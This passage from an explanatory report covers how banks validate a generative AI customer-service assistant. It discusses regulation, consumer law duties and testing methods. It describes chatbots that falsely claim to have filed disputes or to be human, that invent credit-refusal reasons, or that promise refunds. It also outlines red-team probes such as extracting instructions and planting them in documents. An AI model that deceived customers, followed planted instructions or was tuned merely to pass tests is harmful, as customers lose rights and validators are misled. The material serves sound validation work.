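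### Can a model nobody can explain meet these rules?

Supervisors have long wanted validators to understand why a model works. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers whether this is possible with AI. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. It notes that rules on model risk often don't mention explainability, but many ordinary requirements depend on it. For example, it is hard to document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions without knowing what they are.

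Software can produce explanations for some opaque models after the fact. One common method estimates how much each input contributed to a result, for example that an applicant's missed payments lowered their credit score by 30 points and their income raised it by 10. The paper warns that such explanations can be inaccurate or unstable, so two nearly identical applicants might get quite different ones. An unreliable explanation may be worse than none, because a validator who trusts it will stop looking for the real cause.

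Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could use a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risk well, for example through closer monitoring and human oversight. They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital. For these, supervisors could restrict opaque AI to certain exposures or limit how far it can reduce a bank's capital requirement. The distinction is reasonable because a model that sets the requirement too low could go unnoticed until the bank needs the capital.

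The proposal works better for some systems than others. If an opaque fraud model catches 90% of fraudulent payments and an explainable one catches 70%, the bank can measure what it gains by giving up the explanation. No explainable system writes replies as good as the assistant's, but the bank can often check those replies against the card agreement without explaining how the assistant wrote them. These checks don't show whether later replies will be right.

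OSFI already does something close to this by asking model owners to consider how much explainability a use requires and whether a "black box" needs alternative controls. This lets a bank justify the assistant with good test results, a narrow purpose and a quick way to reach staff. Requiring a full account of the model's reasoning would in effect ban the assistant.

### How the approaches differ

The table compares the main texts as of early December 2026. The EU column mostly covers credit scoring, because the AI Act imposes much lighter requirements on ordinary chatbots.

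| | UK | Canada | Singapore | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | SS1/23 | Guideline E-23 | AI risk management guidelines | AI Act | April 2026 model risk guidance |
| Who is covered? | UK-incorporated firms with approved capital models | All federally regulated financial institutions | All financial institutions | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
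| Is generative AI included? | Yes, if it fits the broad definition of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with duties that depend on its use | No |
| Legal force | Supervisory expectations | Supervisory expectations | Supervisory expectations | Law | Non-binding guidance |
| Start date | May 2024 | May 2027 | October 2027 and October 2028 | August 2026 for telling people about chatbots; the same date for credit scoring before the proposed delay | April 2026 |
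| Validation | Independent | Independent, scaled to risk | Scaled to risk | Supplier checks compliance before use | Scaled to materiality, usually before use |
| Documentation | Enough for a knowledgeable outsider to understand the model | Up to 17 listed items, plus development records | AI inventory and records of controls | Technical documents and logs | Scaled to materiality |
| Monitoring | Regular performance checks | Thresholds, version changes and failure plans | Part of the 2028 controls | Continuous, with human oversight | Scaled to materiality |

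Britain and Canada include generative AI in their model risk expectations, so it is reviewed by people who already know how to challenge a model and can stop its launch. This also prevents a bank from avoiding validation by replacing a simple model with a language model. But the expectations are general, and validators who have spent their careers on credit models may apply familiar tests and learn little about a chatbot.

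Separate guidance like Singapore's lets a supervisor address problems specific to AI and include staff from legal, technology and data teams. But it replaces the argument about what counts as a model with one about what counts as AI. In its 2024 review, MAS acknowledged that "considerable ambiguity remains around the definition of AI", even when banks used widely accepted definitions. Most banks in the review had solved this by extending their definitions of a model, so Singapore's approach may be closer to Canada's than the documents' titles suggest.

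The American exclusion leaves each bank to decide whether its chatbot needs independent validation. For an assistant that gives customers advice they may act on, Canada's approach seems the best of the three. OSFI clearly expects an independent review before launch but lets the bank choose the tests. The weakness of this approach is that it makes little allowance for gaps in vendors' documents.

### One assistant in London, Toronto and New York

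Suppose the imaginary US bank offers the card-services assistant to customers in London and Toronto. The assistant uses the same vendor's model and the same software there as in New York, but each city has its own fee schedules and card agreements. The bank accepts disputes for 60 days in New York, 90 in Toronto and 120 in London.

The bank first has to find out which expectations apply. In New York, the April guidance does not cover the assistant, although OCC examiners may ask about it under their November framework. In Toronto, the assistant will come under Guideline E-23 from May 2027, even if the bank operates there through a branch. In London, SS1/23 covers the assistant only if it belongs to a UK-incorporated subsidiary with permission to use its own capital models, so an assistant at a branch falls outside it. UK consumer rules can still apply to what that assistant tells customers.

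The New York office has put the assistant in its medium risk tier, but the Toronto office has to rate it for its own business. Munipalle explains that a parent company's rating may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary or foreign branch. In New York, customers who doubt an answer can phone a large call centre at any hour. If the Toronto call centre closes at six, customers there will rely on the assistant more, and the bank might reasonably rate it high risk there.

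The bank does not need three validation teams. OSFI lets each institution specify who reviews its models, so validators in New York can test the assistant for Toronto if they are independent and know enough about the Canadian product. They should report the results for each city separately. Suppose they ask 300 questions about each city's deadlines and find three wrong answers for New York, three for London and 24 for Toronto. The assistant gets 8% wrong in Toronto because the search sometimes retrieves the American card agreement, whose wording is almost identical. The overall error rate is only 3.3%, which might look tolerable, but if 5,000 customers a month in Toronto ask about deadlines, about 400 will get a wrong answer.

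Vendor updates are harder to coordinate. Suppose the vendor will withdraw the old version 30 days after announcing a new one, but a full review takes 45 days. The US guidance wouldn't prevent the New York office from switching immediately. Under Guideline E-23, the Toronto office should finish its review before switching, which would leave it without a reviewed version for 15 days. During that time, it could use an exceptions policy to run the new version only for simple fee questions and send questions about deadlines to staff. If SS1/23 covers the London subsidiary, its validators would also need to consider the change, and the subsidiary could restrict the assistant in the same way.

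The bank could run the three versions under different rules, with fast updates in New York and slower ones elsewhere. It would then have to investigate complaints about two versions of the model at once, and by the time Canadian validators found a fault, it might have been misleading American customers for weeks. The bank would probably spend less if it used the Canadian standard for the shared parts of the system and added local tests for each city's documents. The New York office would get its updates a little later, but it would have an independent review to show any OCC examiner who asked how the bank had tested them.

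## What does the law require when a chatbot speaks for a bank?

Consumer law sets out what a bank owes its customers, whether an employee or a language model writes the reply. These duties also help the bank distinguish between errors that an accuracy score counts equally. Suppose the card-services assistant gives one customer the wrong closing time for a branch and fails to recognise that another is reporting a stolen payment. The first error causes a wasted trip, but the second may make the bank miss a legal deadline and leave the customer hundreds of dollars short.

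### Reporting a payment the customer didn't make

When a customer in the United States types "There's a $900 payment here I never made" to a bank's chatbot, Regulation E applies if the payment was made with a debit card, and Regulation Z applies if it was made with a credit card.

Under Regulation E, a customer can report an error orally or in writing. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 for debit card purchases) if it provisionally returns the money. A bank may ask customers to send reports to a particular phone number or address, but it then needs reasonable procedures for redirecting those who contact it another way. The assistant therefore has to pass on the report or tell the customer where to make it, and a reply that only explains foreign transaction fees doesn't meet that requirement.

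Suppose the customer writes on Monday 1 June and the assistant treats the message as a question about fees. If the message counts as notice, the ten business days end on 15 June. When the customer phones on 22 June to ask what happened, the employee who answers may think the ten days start with that call.

Delay can also cost the customer money. Someone who reports a lost debit card within two business days of noticing the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised payments. After that, the limit can rise to $500. If an unauthorised payment appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, there may be no limit for later payments. A chatbot that tells a customer to wait and see whether a payment clears could therefore increase the customer's liability.

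Regulation Z caps a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a customer who wants to use the regulation's formal process for billing errors must send a written notice. The bank must receive it within 60 days after sending the first statement that showed the error. A chat message counts as written notice only if the bank has told customers that it accepts electronic notices and how to send them. If it hasn't, a chatbot that replies "I've recorded your dispute" may seriously harm the customer, who will probably not send a written notice as well.

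The starting date matters too. Suppose the imaginary bank's dispute procedures give customers 60 days from the charge. If a customer buys something on 2 March and the bank sends the statement on 31 March, the legal period runs until 30 May, 89 days after the purchase. An assistant that quotes the bank's procedures would give a grounded answer that is legally wrong for a billing error. Lawyers or compliance staff should therefore check the documents before validators test the assistant's answers against them.

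Customers rarely use legal terms, so the test questions should include messages like "someone's been at my account" and "what is this QX Mart thing?" The second might only be a request for information. The assistant can ask a follow-up question or transfer the customer, since an unnecessary transfer takes the bank a few minutes and a missed report could cost the customer $900.

### What the US consumer bureau found in 2023

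In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces many US consumer finance rules, warned that chatbots could miss customers' disputes. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* reported that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and that about 37% of Americans had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry still used simple programs that followed fixed rules and might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words.

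The bureau illustrated its concerns with complaints from the public. One customer was told twice through a chat service that the bank would open a dispute, but the dispute never appeared. Another expected a late fee because a "virtual assistant kept sending me in circles" on the day a payment was due. The bureau called such dead ends "doom loops".

These complaints show that the failures happened but not how often. The "chat agent" in the first customer's complaint may have been a person. Current language models understand unusual phrasing much better than the old programs did, but they can also produce a convincing statement that the bank has opened a dispute when it hasn't. The card-services assistant can't file disputes, so any such statement from it would be false.

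The study was never a rule, and the bureau wrote in a note that it did not intend the study to impose obligations or interpret the law. It is still useful as a list of failures to test for.

### Misleading answers and the Air Canada case

US law bans banks from deceiving customers. A statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decisions, even if nobody at the bank intended it. The assistant could mislead customers by quoting last year's fee or promising a refund it can't give. If 1,000 customers a month ask for a late fee back and, as in the earlier example, 26% of the replies say the bank "will" refund it, 260 people a month receive a promise that may be false. A regulator is more likely to act on a repeated error like this than on one odd reply.

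A company may also have to compensate the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered what the airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused the claim.

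Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

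The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, in Canada or elsewhere. But a bank that blamed its software would probably do no better than Air Canada did. Whether the bank owed compensation would depend on local law, whether the customer reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and whether the answer caused a loss. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer he has 90 days to send a billing error notice, he sends it on day 80, and the bank rejects his otherwise valid $900 claim as late. His case would be quite close to Moffatt's. A general warning to check the card agreement might help the bank a little, but Air Canada lost even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page.

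The tribunal decided the claim on negligence, so a bank's validation records could become evidence. They might show that the bank took reasonable care, or that it knew about the wrong deadline and launched the assistant anyway.

### Refusing credit and giving reasons

The card-services assistant doesn't make credit decisions, but customers may ask it to. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, treats some informal answers as credit denials. In the CFPB's example, a lender evaluates a customer's information and says it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy. The lender has denied an application, even if the customer only meant to ask a question.

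A cardholder might write to a bank's chatbot, "I missed a payment in May. Would you raise my limit to $10,000?" If the chatbot replies, "No, because of the missed payment," the bank may have refused credit without any employee knowing. The chatbot should explain how to apply and leave the decision to the bank's usual process.

A lender generally has to tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell applicants they can request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Applicants who have to request the reasons have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. Under Regulation B, "internal standards" or a failure to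 reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

When a bank asks a language model to explain why it refused an applicant, the model may give a sensible reason, such as high debt, when the scorecard actually rejected the applicant for missed payments. Testers should compare the explanation with the record of the decision, since they can't detect this error from how plausible the explanation sounds.

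*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes that the act also covers business credit. For larger businesses, the CFPB's official interpretation allows the lender to give notice orally or in writing within a reasonable time. Suppose the credit-memo tool misreads a business's $180,000 in available cash as $150,000, exactly enough to cover its loan payments, and the bank refuses the loan. The owner can spot the mistake if the bank says it refused because the business had only $150,000 to cover the payments, but not if the bank gives a vague reason.

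### Which of the bureau's statements remain?

The CFPB published two circulars on AI and refusals of credit. In 2022, it said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2023, it warned them not to choose a reason from a sample form if it didn't match the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on data security, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

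They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew together. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". A summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says the notice did not dispute the documents' content. The bureau mainly no longer wanted to issue guidance.

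The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the statutes and Regulation B. *Artificial Intelligence Models in Financial Services* (Safchuk, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2025) marks both circulars as withdrawn but still describes notices of refusal as a legal requirement. It adds that some data, such as a person's online activity, make the reasons hard to identify. The withdrawal removed an official explanation of how the duty applies to AI, and perhaps some pressure to comply, but banks still may not give false or generic reasons.

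### Equal treatment after the 2026 rule change

US fair-lending rules have changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" on grounds that include race, sex, age and income from public assistance. That wording may be broad enough to cover how a bank answers existing cardholders, as well as whom it lends to.

For decades Regulation B also recognised "disparate impact", under which a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later, the CFPB said in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the act does not authorise such liability. It argued that the act lacks the wording about effects found in some other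 discrimination laws, and that the Federal Reserve had originally relied only on the act's legislative history. The change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026.

The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers statements that show an intent to discriminate, and a customer's negative impression is not enough to establish a violation. Saying "We don't lend to people on benefits" is still an obvious violation, but a reply that steers someone on benefits towards a different product is harder to judge than before.

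Suppose the assistant gets 2% of deadline questions wrong in English and 8% wrong in Spanish, though nobody designed it to do so. Spanish-speaking customers might have argued under the old rule that this difference amounted to discrimination by national origin, but under the new rule the difference alone does not violate the act.

A bank would still be unwise to stop measuring disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that the courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a challenge that two organisations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second suit against the rule. The Supreme Court has also accepted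 disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which matters for mortgage chatbots.

State laws also differ. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Under Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show an intent to discriminate (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services*).

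Each wrong deadline can mislead the customer who receives it. The bank can look for unequal treatment by asking the chatbot the same question in different languages, or by changing only a name or a mention of benefits. It should also compare real conversations, because customers vary in more ways than a tester will think of.

### Privacy and reaching a person

US banks must protect customers' information under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, whether or not the CFPB's data-security circular still applies. The most obvious failure would be a chatbot that reveals one customer's details to another. It might also ask for information it doesn't need, such as a PIN, or customers might volunteer private details to get help. In its 2023 study, the CFPB said chat logs containing personal information should be treated as sensitive.

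It also described a 2018 attack on Ticketmaster UK, in which hackers inserted malicious code into a vendor's chatbot on the payments page. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards. Testers who only graded the chatbot's answers would have missed the problem, so a bank also needs security tests of the surrounding software.

Federal law gives Americans no general right to speak to a person at their bank, but it requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to respond in good time when customers request information about their accounts. In a 2023 opinion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said banks might violate this requirement by forcing customers to deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand them. That opinion is also on the CFPB's list of withdrawn documents, but the statute remains. If a customer trying to report fraud can't get past the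 chatbot, the bank could also breach its duties under Regulation E.

Some states require a chatbot to identify itself. Stapleton and Bomberger describe a Utah law that requires companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. In regulated occupations, they must disclose it prominently in higher-risk interactions, which can include financial advice. This disclosure is easy to test, and the assistant should never answer that it is human.

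### Hong Kong's rules for customer-facing generative AI

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, has issued expectations specifically for customer-facing generative AI. *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular issued on 19 August to all the institutions the HKMA authorises, extends principles from 2019 on governance, fairness, disclosure and privacy. The HKMA's online register lists the circular as current.

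The board and senior managers remain accountable for everything the AI decides or does. They should use an appropriate committee to consider its effects on customers, and define its scope clearly enough that staff don't use it for other purposes. They also have to make sure the bank validates the model.

The HKMA wants a "human-in-the-loop" in the early stage of deployment to ensure that outputs are accurate and not misleading. For the card-services assistant, the bank could begin with 5,000 conversations a month and have an employee approve each reply. At two minutes per conversation, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The HKMA doesn't define when the early stage ends, so the bank would need to decide what evidence would justify ending this review.

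Customers should also be able to opt out of generative AI during this stage and request human intervention, "as far as practicable". If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should let customers ask for a person to review the AI's decisions. The HKMA also accepts other measures with the same effect. When a customer asks about a dispute deadline, an opt-out is more useful than a review, because a customer who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to request a review.

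The bank must disclose that it uses generative AI and explain the AI's purpose and limitations. A notice such as "This is an AI assistant. It can make mistakes, and it cannot file a dispute for you" would be much more useful than a general statement about innovation. The bank must also avoid unfair bias and comply with Hong Kong's privacy law.

The HKMA defines hallucination broadly, to include answers that omit important information or are irrelevant. The answer "You have 60 days to dispute a charge" could therefore count as a hallucination even if the number is right, because it doesn't say when the 60 days start or how to send the notice. The HKMA also encourages banks to use AI to protect customers, for example by identifying customers who need a clearer explanation or by warning customers of possible fraud.

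### The UK Consumer Duty

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces the duty and applies it to AI as it does to other technology. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI.

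Under the duty, a bank's communications should help customers make informed decisions in time to act on them. If the assistant in London gives a correct answer in six dense paragraphs and customers still miss the deadline, a test of factual accuracy won't reveal the problem. The bank should ask some customers what they understood and check what they did next.

The duty also requires firms to provide customer support without unreasonable barriers. An assistant that repeatedly sends a bereaved customer to the same help page would be hard to defend, although the duty doesn't give everyone a right to a human adviser. In an April 2024 update on AI, the FCA said a firm may fail to act in good faith if its AI produces worse outcomes for some groups and it can't objectively justify the difference. That makes the gap between English and Spanish answers a more direct regulatory concern in Britain than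 under the new US federal rule.

This focus on outcomes sets a higher standard than requiring each sentence to be true, but it is less precise. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

### Failures and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a bank in 2025 or 2026 for a wrong answer from a generative chatbot. This is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because customers may not notice errors and banks can settle complaints privately.

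The closest US enforcement case involved Cleo AI, a cash-advance company that the Federal Trade Commission accused in March 2025 of deceiving customers about how much money they could get and how quickly. Stapleton and Bomberger explain that the company used AI to assess applicants, but that the commission objected to its marketing. It had advertised money "today" or "instantly", although the money could arrive later unless the customer paid an extra fee. The case shows that ordinary deception law still applies to companies that use AI, but it didn't involve a chatbot's mistake.

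Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a different problem with a voice bot. The bot may have answered many questions correctly, but the bank misjudged how many people it still needed to answer the phones. In July 2025 the bank announced 45 job cuts in customer service, saying the bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank's union said calls were rising and managers were offering staff overtime. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the employees.

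### From legal duties to error severities

The imaginary bank can use these duties to sort errors before it starts testing. In the table, a critical error is one that could make a customer lose an important right, expose private data or openly discriminate, and staff should investigate every such case. A serious error could cause a smaller loss or unfair treatment, and a minor one causes little harm. The bank defined these classes itself, and they are not a legal scale. They also don't determine how many errors of each class the bank can accept.

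| Duty | Type of error | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on reports of unauthorised payments | Missed report | Treats "I never made this payment" as a fee question | Critical |
| Respect dispute rights | Wrong deadline or procedure | Says a chat message is enough when the bank requires a letter | Critical |
| Don't mislead customers | Wrong fee or false promise | Promises to refund a $30 late fee | Serious |
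| Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Accidental refusal or invented reason | Blames high debt when the real reason was missed payments | Serious |
| Don't discriminate | Openly discriminatory statement | Says the bank doesn't lend to people on benefits | Critical |
| Treat customers equally | Worse answers for one group | Gets more deadlines wrong in Spanish than in English | Serious, or critical if customers lose dispute rights |
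| Protect privacy | Disclosure to the wrong person | Reveals another customer's payments | Critical |
| Give access to help | Failed transfer to staff | Ignores repeated requests for a person | Serious, or critical if the customer is reporting fraud |
| Disclose the use of AI | False identity | Claims to be a human employee | Serious |
| Communicate clearly | Awkward but accurate answer | Repeats the correct fee twice | Minor |

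## How is a generative model tested before customers use it?

The bank has sorted the possible errors by severity, and its validators must now find out how often the card-services assistant makes them. They can still organise the work under the headings of the 2011 guidance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list eleven weaknesses of language models in their 2025 framework and match each to a review under conceptual soundness or outcomes analysis. The last column of the table applies those reviews to the assistant.

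| Heading | Weakness | Review of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Vendors share few details | Read the published evidence on the model and ask why the developers chose it |
| Conceptual soundness | Private, unrepresentative or badly labelled data | Check the documents, test questions and grades |
| Conceptual soundness | Poor instructions or settings | Read the standing instructions and ask why the temperature is what it is |
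| Conceptual soundness | Opaque reasoning | Trace each statement in a reply to a passage |
| Conceptual soundness | Bias | Compare answers for different customers |
| Conceptual soundness | Unjustified complexity | Compare it with a simpler system |
| Outcomes analysis | Varying answers with many qualities to grade | Use several measures and repeat the questions |
| Outcomes analysis | Failure on unfamiliar wording | Reword the questions |
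| Outcomes analysis | Hidden weak spots and attacks | Look for topics with bad results and try to misuse it |
| Outcomes analysis | False statements | Check replies against the documents |
| Outcomes analysis | Offensive language | Screen a large number of replies |

The framework is a useful checklist, but it contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any of these tests work. Most of the evidence on that comes from studies published in 2026.

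### Permitted use and design

The validators start with the statement of permitted use, because they can't call a reply wrong until they know what the assistant is for. They turn each sentence of the statement into a test. For example, "Gives no advice on loans" becomes a set of loan questions that the assistant should decline.

They then review the design. The developers should be able to explain why they chose this vendor's model and what it adds. If the bank's old chatbot already answers most fee questions with prewritten replies, a language model has to do noticeably better to justify the extra risk. The standing instructions may conflict, for example by requiring a definite answer while forbidding guesses. The document store may still hold last year's fee schedule. A filter that blocks replies containing account numbers may work as intended but leave the customer with an empty screen.

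A strong language model does not make up for faults like these. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience validating generative AI at financial institutions to argue that banks should validate the whole system. They divide the work into data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation. The assistant's validators should therefore test the version customers will use, including its search, filters and hand-over to staff, and not just the vendor's model.

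### Building the test set

Each test question needs an answer key that specifies the facts a good reply must contain, the passages that support them, and whether the assistant should answer, decline or transfer the customer. For the question "How long do I have to dispute a double charge on my credit card?", the key would include the fact that the bank must receive a written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. In this example, compliance staff have already corrected the bank's dispute procedures, which had counted the 60 days from the date of the charge.

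The assistant has no conversations before launch, but the validators can take questions from call-centre transcripts and the old chatbot's logs, with personal details removed. A simple random sample would contain mostly questions about late fees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest converting the questions into lists of numbers, as a RAG search does with documents, then grouping similar questions and sampling from every group.

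The validators might choose 600 ordinary questions this way and add 250 rare but serious cases, such as reports of stolen cards, and 150 questions outside the permitted use. They should report results for the three sets separately. Serious cases make up a quarter of the test but perhaps 1% of real conversations, so an overall average would not describe performance on serious cases or in real conversations. They also need versions of the same questions in Spanish, with spelling mistakes, and in the short phrases people type on their phones.

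Language models can write some of the questions. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a test of Ryt AI, a banking assistant, on 2,000 conversations, some with up to ten earlier turns. A language model drafted the conversations, and experts corrected the facts and checked for compliance with regulations. This is an easy way to fill gaps, but a model may write tidier messages than a worried customer would, so real questions should make up most of the set. The validators should also keep some questions secret from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the assistant until it passed them.

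### Six measures of a good answer

A single score would hide the cause of a fault, so the validators use several measures. The results below are invented.

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Share of the necessary passages that the search finds | The answer needs four passages and the search finds three: 75% |
| Groundedness | Share of a reply's statements that the retrieved passages support | The passages support four of five statements: 80% |
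| Correctness | Share of replies with no false statement, judged by the answer key | 188 of 200 replies: 94% |
| Completeness | Share of the required facts that a reply includes | It gives the deadline and address but not the start date: 67% |
| Proper refusal | Share of out-of-scope questions that the assistant declines | It declines 46 of 50 loan questions: 92% |
| Consistency | Share of questions that it answers correctly every time | It gets 170 of 200 questions right on all five tries: 85% |

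Low recall indicates a problem with the search or the documents. If recall is high but groundedness is low, the model is adding claims that the retrieved documents don't support. An assistant that declined every question would score 100% on proper refusal, so the validators should also count how often it declines questions it should answer.

Correctness and completeness matter most to the customer, and the other measures mainly help explain failures. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes a test of banking support, similarly counts a case as passed only if the system reaches the right outcome and tells the customer every required fact. It records groundedness and retrieval recall for information only.

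### Reworded and repeated questions

To test rewording, the validators rephrase a question without changing its meaning and check that the answer stays the same. They can also reorder the retrieved passages, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest. To test repetition, they ask exactly the same question many times. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) combines the two tests by treating a model's behaviour as a distribution, the share of runs that produce each answer, and measuring how much it changes when the question is reworded. Garcia-Lorite works at the Spanish bank BBVA and Merino at the insurer VidaCaixa.

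In their first experiment, they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to classify the risk of a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The debt payments are 40% of income, and the rules in the prompt classed anything from 30% to 50% as medium risk. They tried five ways of asking, with 100 runs and three temperatures. The model sometimes wrongly answered "High", and how often depended strongly on the wording. Telling it to review the ratio did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

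One wording asked for the classification before the explanation. Some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. These replies were wrong if graders counted only the first classification, but every reply to that wording was correct if graders read to the end. Grading the opening sentence would be safer for the card-services assistant, since a customer may read no further.

The second experiment asked the model to name the best album ever, a question with no right answer. In 50 runs at the lowest temperature, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10% of the time. When the user claimed to be American, the shares became 36% and 64%. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is ½Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, which here is ½(0.54 + 0.54) = 0.54. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer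 in common.

The validators could group the assistant's replies about a deadline by meaning. Suppose 96% give the right deadline, 3% wrongly count it from the purchase and 1% tell the customer to phone. When the customer mentions being on benefits, the shares change to 88%, 10% and 2%. The distance between the two sets of shares is 0.08, and the validators should find out why they differ, because benefits have nothing to do with the deadline. The distance doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, so the validators still have to read them.

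Garcia-Lorite and Merino also tested a simple control, in which the user said they disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the user said this in a separate, earlier message, the model still named the album in 4% of runs at the two higher temperatures. When the statement and the question were in the same message, the model named it in none of the 300 runs. Testers should therefore put the standing instructions exactly where the live system puts them.

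The experiments covered one small model and two narrow tasks, with temperatures higher than a bank would probably choose, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. But the method needs only the model's replies, so a bank can use it without seeing inside its vendor's model. It is also expensive and can miss rare answers. In one condition, 50 runs produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven.

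### Misuse and the hand-over to staff

Some customers will try to make the assistant do things it shouldn't. Testers can ask it for another customer's details or its standing instructions, provoke it into offensive language, or press it to promise a refund. They can also plant an instruction in a test document to see whether the model follows it. Testers need to repeat each attempt, because real attackers will. A trick that works 2% of the time will probably fail on the first try, but someone who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

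Many failures appear only over a whole conversation, since each reply might look fine by itself. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta tests assistants that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An assistant may ask for information the customer has already given, contradict an earlier promise, or fail to notice that the customer is repeating a question because the answers don't help.

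Testers can't find these faults just by replaying old conversations. If the assistant asks a different question from the one the employee asked, the customer's recorded "yes" may make no sense. Luo and Gao instead have a language model play the customer, after checking that it keeps to its assigned task. Simulated customers can be fairly reliable. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), people checked 194 simulated conversations with a bank and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could spoil the test.

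To test the hand-over to an employee, the validators might simulate 100 customers who report a stolen card in different words. If the assistant transfers 97 of them but seven of the transcripts don't reach the employee, those seven customers have to start again, and only 90 of the 100 hand-overs have worked properly. The validators should also test what happens at night or when the queue is full, and count unnecessary transfers.

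Luo and Gao separate model failures from gaps in the business's information. If the assistant can't explain a new card's fees because nobody added them to the document store, the owner of the documents has to fix the problem, and a better model wouldn't help.

### Can a language model grade the answers?

Asking 1,000 questions five times each produces 5,000 replies. Grading them at two minutes each would take staff about 167 hours, and they would have to repeat the work after every major change.

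Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automatic checks for false statements. In the first, a model compares a reply with its source and scores whether the reply contradicts the source. The second generates several more replies to the same question and looks for disagreements, so it would miss any mistake that the assistant makes every time. The third turns the main facts in a reply into questions, has a model answer them separately, and compares the results.

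An LLM judge is more flexible. It receives the question, the reply, written criteria, and either the answer key or retrieved passages, and returns a grade. A judge that answers one narrow question, such as "Does the reply give the right deadline?", is easier to check than one that scores overall quality from 1 to 5. Luo and Gao use separate judges for different qualities and combine their grades by fixed rules.

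To calibrate a judge, two employees independently grade the same sample of replies and settle their disagreements. The judge then grades the sample, and the validators study where its grades differ from the employees' grades. They rewrite the criteria if necessary, then test the judge on new replies, since it may have improved only on the replies used to correct it.

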